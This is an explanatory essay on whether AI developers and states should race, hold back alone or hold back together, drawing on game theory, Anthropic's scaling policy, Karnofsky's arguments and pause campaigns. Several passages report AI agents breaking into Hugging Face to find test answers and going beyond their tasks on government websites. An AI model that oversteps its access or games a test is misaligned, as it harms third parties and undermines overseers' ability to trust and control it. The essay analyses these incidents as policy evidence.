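# Racing, Unilateral Restraint and Coordinated Restraint in AI Development

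## What it means to race, to hold back alone and to hold back together

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and their governments increasingly treat the result as a matter of national power. Many of the people doing the work think it could end in catastrophe. Their central fear is loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue aims that nobody intended and nobody can any longer correct. A developer or country that shares this fear and has rivals must decide how fast to move. It can stay in the race and try to be the most careful competitor, slow down whatever the others do, or work for a slowdown that binds the others as well.

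Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes the problem using the capability of a developer's best system and the developer's "safety range", meaning the most capable system it could build safely. Safety research widens the range, testing and forecasting show where it ends, and restraint keeps development inside it while that work continues. A lone developer would only need patience. When there are several, a careful developer may stay inside its range while a careless one exceeds its own, and each has reason to fear that the other will gain customers or power by hurrying. The capability frontier is the level of the best system that any developer has, released or not. A lead is the distance between one developer or country and the next, usually measured in months.

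### Two questions that separate the strategies

We can sort most proposals by whether the actor slows down and, if it does, whether its slowing depends on what rivals do.

| Strategy | Slows down? | Depends on rivals slowing too? | Main variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | No | – | Racing outright; racing responsibly |
| Unilateral restraint | Yes | No | Burning a lead; dropping out |
| Coordinated restraint | Yes | Yes | Regulation within a country; agreements between companies or states; restraint imposed by force |

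A developer that races outright builds AI as fast as it can, whatever the state of safety work. A developer that races responsibly stays at or near the frontier while trying to be safer than its rivals and to improve their conduct, for instance by publishing safety research or lobbying for rules. It may spend heavily on safety and still be racing. The difference between racing and restraint is one of degree, and a company that holds a model for three more weeks of testing but stays level with its competitors is still in the race.

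In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who by then worked for the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "individual" from "collective" restraint. One actor can carry out individual restraint by itself. In collective restraint, several actors slow down because they interact with each other or with an outsider such as a regulator. Individual restraint comes in two forms. An actor burns a lead when it is far enough ahead to slow down and spend the time on safety without falling behind. It drops out when it slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith says an actor may drop out because it thinks the risk of continuing is too high, refuses to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will, hopes to ease the pressure on others a little, or wants to act as it would have everyone in its position act. An actor that has dropped out can still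 do safety research and share it.

A leader's slowdown is unilateral if no competitor has to slow in return, even if the leader considers how close the next competitor is when deciding. Suppose a company is six months ahead and stops while its rival continues at the old speed. After four months, its lead is down to two months. After eight, it is two months behind and has dropped out of the race, whatever it called its decision. At half speed, the same lead would have lasted a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a pause between two leading AI powers, adds that even a slowdown that keeps the leader in front shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up.

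Unilateral restraint needs only one cautious actor. It also doesn't require concentrating power over AI development in a few hands, which Carlsmith counts among the main dangers of collective restraint. But an actor that uses its lead to slow down gains only as much time as the lead lasts, and any actor that keeps racing after others drop out still poses the original risk.

Carlsmith places forms of coordinated restraint on a spectrum from "imposed by a single actor" to "fully voluntary". Treaties are near the voluntary end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has drafted one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would act by unanimous consensus and approve inspections, while a technical body tracked AI chips. Plan A, from the forecasting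 group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the same two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040.

States can also use threats to restrain each other. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, a state limits AI development at home and threatens to sabotage its rivals' projects unless they do the same. This is coordinated restraint even without a signed agreement, because each side's restraint depends on the other's. It is doubtful that the arrangement would hold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor and that sabotage might fail to stop progress, and Carlsmith finds the arrangement dangerously unstable. Still, because such schemes exist, the odds of restraint between countries are not the same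 as the odds of a friendly treaty.

Conditional commitments, which are promises to slow down if stated conditions are met, span more than one row of the table. A developer that promises to slow down once it has a clear lead has announced in advance that it will burn the lead. One that promises to slow down if its rivals do has offered coordinated restraint. The "if-then commitments" described in a primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, depend on a model's capabilities rather than on what rivals do. If a model can, for example, walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. A company that keeps such a promise while its competitors continue is therefore holding back alone, but a regulator that imposes the same rule on all of them has coordinated their restraint.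 States could make similar commitments. *New AI safety treaty paper out* outlines a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Some people want unilateral restraint to lead to coordinated restraint. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

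### Companies and countries

The same measure can be both coordinated and unilateral, because AI companies compete within countries that also compete with each other. For example, an American law limiting the training of frontier models would be coordinated restraint among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since each would slow down knowing that the others must too. It would also be unilateral restraint by the United States towards China. The objection that rivals will pull ahead would therefore no longer apply among the companies bound by the law, but it would still apply between the two countries.

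AI companies have been asking for joint restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted government-backed rules holding all of them to the same standard at the same time, because a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* starts from a similar worry at the national level, that a government restraining its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme.

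The levels also differ in who could coordinate restraint. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a country, because states exist partly to solve coordination problems among private parties. No body has authority over the United States and China as a government has over its companies, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable because it would concentrate so much power. Coalitions fall between the two levels. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an "entente" of democracies that would use inducements and pressure to bring other countries into a common regime. Members of such a coalition would coordinate their restraint from the start, but outsiders would have no obligations until they joined or yielded to the pressure.

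### What it is that slows

"Slowing down" can apply to training new models, using models for a company's own work, or releasing them to customers. A company that finishes a model but keeps it from the public has delayed a product without making its most capable system any less capable, and rivals may find its lead harder to judge. Internal use is easy to overlook, but according to Quartz, Anthropic argued in its June call that AI systems already speed up AI development meaningfully. If so, a company could stop training, keep using its existing models to search for better methods, and then resume training from a stronger position.

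Many proposals for a pause cover only training. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The proposal would have allowed existing chatbots to stay in service.

Pausing also differs from pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models both with two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero, which is pausing, to one, which is racing. A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two totals. The frontier's distance above a safety threshold measures how far the leader has got ahead of safety. If the threshold rises at a third of the maximum speed and the frontier is level with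 it, firms can pace themselves by moving at a third of full speed. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they may have to pause first to let safety work catch up.

In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but sets no date for using them. Carlsmith is wary of picturing one big pause after which the race resumes unaltered, and prefers restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability, with a realistic way of earning permission for the next. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favours a long slowdown that starts as soon as possible and lasts until superintelligence arrives, so that nobody has to pick the right moment to stop or restart.

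Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" differently in *Demonstrating Restraint*, to mean a state showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. A state could show this while developing AI as fast as it can.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes how rivals affect one another's incentives. In a game with two actors, A and B, which may be companies or states, each can hold back or race. A payoff table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to each actor, with A's number first. The numbers are meant to include everything the actor cares about, including its fear of catastrophe. A best reply is the option that serves an actor best given what the other does. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing only its own.

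In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

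Now exchange the 3s and the 4s. The result is a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to go off after a hare:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the best reply to racing. But if B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. Carlsmith argues that AI may resemble this game more than the prisoner's dilemma, because catastrophe could be bad enough that an actor would be worse off racing even if its rival did not.

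The two games are easy to confuse because in both, the actor that restrains alone gets 1, the worst payoff in the table. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can realistically slow down alone. Both claims fit a stag hunt equally well. To tell which game the labs are in, we would need to know whether a lab would still race if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

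An agreement has to do different things in the two games. If we treat the numbers as amounts and call A's estimate of the probability that B restrains p, then in the stag hunt A expects 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one half, so reassuring each side about the other may be enough. But cooperation can also fail simply because each side expects the other to race, which is why Carlsmith warns that writing it off can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the prisoner's dilemma A expects 3p + (1 − p) from restraint and 4p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B, so an agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on whoever races would be enough, because racing would then bring A 2 instead of 4 if B restrains and 0 instead of 2 if B races, making restraint the better choice in both cases.

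Real rivals are less alike than A and B. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard and works out, for each, when it would stop if the other stopped and when it would stop if the other raced. Rivals can also choose speeds between racing and stopping. In the model of competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way. An actor that does not believe in the danger may be in neither game. It would race whatever others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would prefer a joint race to joint restraint.

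### A mutual pause mistaken for a lone one

In public debate, people often answer a proposal that both sides hold back by describing what happens when only one does, which is a different cell in these tables. The blogger Scott Alexander satirised this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of a pause. The supporter suggests that America negotiate a transparent and mutually enforceable pause with China. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would race ahead, and gives the same answer to everything that follows.

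The supporter's repeated guesses about the opponent's real worry are more useful than the joke. China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A pause might forfeit the benefits of AI, or take away the chatbots people already use. These are all objections to coordinated restraint, and the supporter has a reply to each, including mutual monitoring of data centres and a pause on training that leaves existing models running. The complaint that China would carry on regardless is an objection to unilateral restraint, which is a different plan.

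Some criticism does address restraint that is conditional and coordinated. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* considers a version with agreed risk thresholds and verification among the few actors able to build frontier systems. It raises the political objection, which may be wrong, that states will not restrain a technology they increasingly associate with survival, influence and military advantage.

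Alexander's supporter also says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, challenges anyone who disagrees to name someone who does, and quotes advocates of a pause as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop, so that no country is at a disadvantage. David Krueger, a speaker at protests for a pause, describes company leaders agreeing to pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world, and points out that America never pauses alone. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign.

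PauseAI's proposal has called for both unilateral and coordinated restraint. In October 2024, PauseAI wrote, "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", and named the United States and even California as the places to begin because nearly all the leading companies are there. It added that a global pause was necessary because countries and companies could not be expected to risk their competitive advantage for long if others did not pause too. The February 2025 version repeated the quoted sentence and the argument for a global pause (PauseAI, 2025). The April 2026 version kept that argument (PauseAI, 2026).

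Alexander is right that the treaty is the main demand. But a call for one country to start at once is a call for unilateral restraint by that country, even when those making it expect the restraint to be brief and want other countries to follow. Such a pause by the United States would coordinate the American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue, so opponents who ask what China would do in the meantime have understood this proposal correctly.

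## The case for staying in the race and being safer than rivals

What rivals would do in the meantime is also where the case for racing responsibly begins. Anthropic is its best-known exponent, so much of the argument comes from the company's documents and staff, but any developer that fears a catastrophe could reason the same way:

1. Other developers will keep building more capable AI whatever a careful developer does.
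2. If the careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace and the danger grows.
3. A developer at the frontier can do safety research on the strongest models.
4. It can also set an example that competitors copy, and it has more influence on policy.
5. A careful developer therefore makes the world safer by staying in the race.

Each listed premise is an empirical claim. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the careful developer doesn't speed up its rivals enough to cancel the good it does.

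### How well the steps hold up

If one company stopped, competitors could take its place. When Anthropic called for a joint slowdown mechanism in June 2026, it said that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change which company led, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese developers rarely trail them by more than six to twelve months.

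Rivals might not carry on exactly as before if one company held back. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, according to the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These episodes suggest that the leading companies respond to each other's caution as well as to each other's speed. They don't suggest that OpenAI would stop training if Anthropic did, and halting a rollout is much easier than halting training.

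If a careful developer leaves the race, how much the danger grows depends on who remains. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be the first to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one is first and 20% if either of the others is, so the overall risk is about 17%. If the careful developer leaves and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20%. But if its presence makes the race more hectic and raises everybody's risk by a quarter, the overall risk with it in the race is about 21%, slightly higher than if it left. Staying in reduces the overall risk only if it raises everybody's risk by less than a fifth. If the careful developer's example also persuades the other two to cut their risk from 20% to 16%, its presence can raise everybody's risk by about two-fifths before it does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but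 people who accept that rivals will continue can still disagree about staying in, because they disagree about how much a careful company improves its rivals' safety and how much it hurries them.

The claim about research has become more plausible as models have improved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. That is a reason to want access to strong models, though not necessarily to build the strongest. Being at the frontier also doesn't guarantee that a company will use its position for safety. *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan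 Times) reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Safety research may need less computing power than training does, so the figure isn't conclusive evidence of how seriously the company takes that research, but it is low for a company that gives safety research as one of its reasons for racing.

Amodei calls the hoped-for effect on competitors a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that it works partly through publishing safety techniques that others can adopt and partly through the job market. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to name it to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert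 similar pressure.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first one, and that some companies added similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. We can't tell how much of this would have happened anyway, and Anthropic is judging its own influence. Anthropic also acknowledges that evidence of dangerous capabilities did not move other companies and governments to act together, as it had hoped. The evidence proved ambiguous, and American federal policy turned towards competitiveness and growth.

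### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic used to combine racing with a promise to stop under certain conditions. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Its if-then commitments required stricter safeguards for more capable models. They applied whether or not competitors did the same, but Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones.

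The company specified the earlier sets of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. It expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic released in February 2026, dropped the promise. The company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on what many actors do and no single one can secure it. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely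 enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also faced a practical difficulty. It had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but the later ones might require protecting its models from the world's most capable intelligence agencies. The think tank RAND has called that level of security "currently not possible" and said achieving it would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

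Instead, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks all frontier developers should have to do. Version 3.4 lists both side by side for several capability levels, three of which appear here in simplified form.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
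| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting threats | Make the same argument, but for well-resourced teams as well |
| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

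The two columns nearly match in the top row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but they differ widely in the bottom row. The company expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks of AI that can automate research, but says it can't unilaterally guarantee how safe such AI will be. It no longer promises to wait until it can make that guarantee, apart from a few commitments that depend on what competitors do. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases those commitments don't cover.

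The rewritten policy also has a procedure for using the argument that rivals will build the technology anyway. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies continuing partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, as well as from the chief executive. Publishing this reasoning makes it harder for the company to rely on it unnoticed, but Anthropic still makes the decision itself.

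Outside reactions to the rewrite focused on whether openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one that the company might not honour. The research organisation GovAI thinks it is, but worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gives the company credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future coordination harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. This is a real drawback for a strategy that is supposed to work by example, because competitors can also copy a company that weakens its commitments.

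### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doesn't regard it as a sad necessity. He helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and says their main purpose was to make companies prepare safeguards in time and to try out practices that regulators might later require, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause. He thinks ambitious but achievable public targets serve those purposes better than a threat to stop work.

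The old policy's later targets were not achievable in the time available. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing the company just as much. The policy also put pressure on the people assessing the models. Everyone had a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed one of the later thresholds, because otherwise the company would have to slow down or stop. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but says the pressure was noticeable.

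A pause might still be worthwhile if it alerted the world to the danger. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because of a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were safe without them. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company that might win the race is also in a better position to propose that everybody stop, because the proposal would not seem desperate.

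Karnofsky goes further and says that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and that the prisoner's dilemma describes it badly. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But that would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing while the other pauses. The prisoner's dilemma wouldn't fit if these companies preferred a race even to a pause that bound everyone. They would then have no reason to agree to such a pause, and only regulation or some other outside pressure would hold them back. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to judge whether they have this preference.

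Karnofsky can still imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, including to raise the alarm, and he wouldn't want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But he objects to promising a pause in advance, because he thinks nobody can yet specify the right circumstances well enough.

It is a good argument against fixed promises. The prediction that warnings would fail to persuade people has held up less well. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could have been catastrophic, and gives the incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Within about two months of the incident,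 the heads of the main rival companies were endorsing slower progress. Evidence about loss of control therefore persuaded competitors sooner than Karnofsky's experience with biological weapons would suggest. Governments were not persuaded, and Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

### A lead for democracies

The national version of the argument replaces the careful company with a democratic country and its careless rivals with an authoritarian one, usually China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei set out to plan for the dangers of powerful AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarizes him as arguing that autocracies might use it for repression, so democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of them but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. In November, Amodei said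 a pause would be both infeasible and undesirable, and gave the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason.

The two versions differ on what counts as losing. A company that races responsibly would have no reason to mind being overtaken by an equally careful rival. Someone who wants a democratic lead would mind being overtaken by China even if Chinese developers were more careful than American ones, because of what the Chinese government might do with AI that worked perfectly.

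Even if a democratic lead matters, democracies don't necessarily have to develop AI as fast as they can, because they can stay ahead partly by holding China back. Amodei supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips for this reason. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI while their governments seek whatever coordination with China is possible. A lead of six to twelve months would leave some room for that.

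The national argument also doesn't give any particular American company a reason to race. If Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI and Google would remain in the race. Anthropic could cite the national lead as a reason to race only if its own departure would shrink that lead appreciably, or if it thought the remaining American companies would handle the lead badly. The second reason is a return to the argument about careful companies.

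In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi puts the American advantage higher than Amodei does and considers the risk of China catching up manageable. Amodei also appears to be objecting to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and thezvi would like him to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. The fear of authoritarian states getting there first would not apply to such a pause, though Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, still would.

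The emphasis on winning may also make such a pause less likely. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi argues that an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. China's response to Amodei's September proposal fits that worry. Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto. Beijing might have objected to any American proposal, but combining an invitation to cooperate with chip restrictions gives it an easy reason to refuse.

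A simpler case for speed does not depend on rivals being reckless. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will see delay mainly as a loss. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if that is right, a year's delay could lead to a great many deaths. A person who shares that hope but not the fear of catastrophe has good reason to race outright. Arguments about trust or verification won't change that person's mind, because the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is. The existence of people with this view also strengthens the case for racing responsibly, since they are the rivals most likely to carry on if others stop.

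### If every developer argues this way

Every leading company, not just Anthropic, could tell itself that the others will continue, that it is more careful than they are, and that it should therefore stay in the race. They can't all be the most careful, but if they all believed they were, the result would be the race they say they fear. The argument about small contributions has the same weakness. If any four of five developers would create nearly the same danger as all five, each can truthfully say that its leaving would change little, even though the five together create all of the danger.

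The argument also gives a company an incentive to overestimate its own safety. In the example with three developers, suppose the one that puts its own risk at 10% is mistaken and the true figure is 20%, like everyone else's. Unless it makes the others safer, its presence does not reduce the danger, and any hurry it causes does only harm. Yet believing the lower figure allows it to keep its revenue, its staff and its place at the frontier. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, fears they will add to the pressure to protect its lead.

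The natural remedy is to have outsiders judge a company's safety. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with employee-like access, although thezvi says that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything this phrase implies. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must also obtain an external review of a risk report in two cases. The first is when the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, in which case the review may be private. These checks can expose a company that exaggerates its safety, but they would be more useful here if they included a comparison with competitors, because the argument for staying in the race depends on being safer than rivals.

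The worry that staying in the race speeds it up is harder to answer. Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, and that being in front also accelerates the field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. That estimate measures Anthropic's own speed, and it is much harder to say how much Anthropic has sped up OpenAI or Google.

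A developer could reduce the harm by staying close behind the leader. Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works from there, though less powerfully. Yet Anthropic has also said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by its critic Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Amodei's more cautious claim is right, a careful developer could keep much of its influence without pushing the frontier forward, and the argument for staying in the race would justify following much more easily than leading.

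Anthropic's defenders can reply that any acceleration it caused by entering the race has already happened. Competitors would keep the knowledge and funding they have gained even if Anthropic left now. So someone could think that founding the company was a mistake and still want it to stay. This reply is sound about past acceleration, but it doesn't apply to the company's next model, which could push rivals to move faster again.

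Amodei replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. thezvi accepts that the company gave up a lot by making such choices but suspects that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

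Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would find this out in time, or why it would then stop. The first doubt is more pressing in Karnofsky's grey zone, where a developer could spend years unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. It might never reach the belief that is supposed to make it stop, and by this argument it should keep going in the meantime.

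## The case for slowing down without waiting for rivals

A developer that can't tell whether its models are safe could also slow down until it can, even if no other developer does. If it is far enough ahead, it can do this by using up its lead, though it might have wanted that margin later. Otherwise it has to drop out of the race, losing its place at the frontier and eventually much of its revenue and influence. Dropping out therefore needs stronger reasons, and some of the reasons people give for it have nothing to do with making a catastrophe less likely.

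### Burning a lead

A developer that is ahead can use up some of its lead by slowing down without letting a more careless rival overtake it. It still has the strongest models to study and can speed up again if a rival gets close. Someone who accepts the whole argument for racing responsibly can therefore still want the leader to slow down while its lead lasts.

The policy gives little guidance on how hard to race for a lead. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races to gain a lead they can later use up by slowing down, nobody may gain much of one. A company could promise to slow down once it is clearly ahead, then race for years without ever getting far enough ahead to have to keep the promise.

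OpenAI slowed down on its own twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding success, were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In late September it suspended training of its newest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their tasks on American government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*.

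These pauses don't fit either form of lone restraint neatly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the need for better safeguards, rather than a comfortable lead, as the reason for slowing down, but the company did not stop for long enough to leave the race. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks to fix faults it has found, although OpenAI later said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They are weak evidence about a pause of months or years, when rivals would have time to get well ahead. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*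 (2026).

### Reasons to drop out

One reason to drop out of the race is that exposing everyone to a grave risk is wrong, even if somebody else will do it anyway. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, takes this view in a comment on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an essay on not building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Elmore thinks every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do.

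In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but could take a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and speed up the research. The argument for racing responsibly seems to imply that George should accept. Williams thought such reasoning leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. Someone who agrees with Williams can drop out of the AI race without showing that this reduces the danger. The obvious reply is that the victims of a catastrophe are no better off because a careful company took no part in causing it. A government would find it harder than a company to use Williams's reason for dropping out, because it also has a duty to protect its citizens from whatever a rival might do with the technology.

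Two dangerous projects can be worse than one, which also weakens the argument that "somebody else will do it anyway." Suppose two developers each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both continue, the chance of a catastrophe is 36%. If one drops out, it falls to 20%, even though the other carries on as before. Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers, arguing that racing can add to the risk a rival creates if the two projects don't fail in all the same circumstances. If they do, or if only the first project to finish matters, dropping out may not help.

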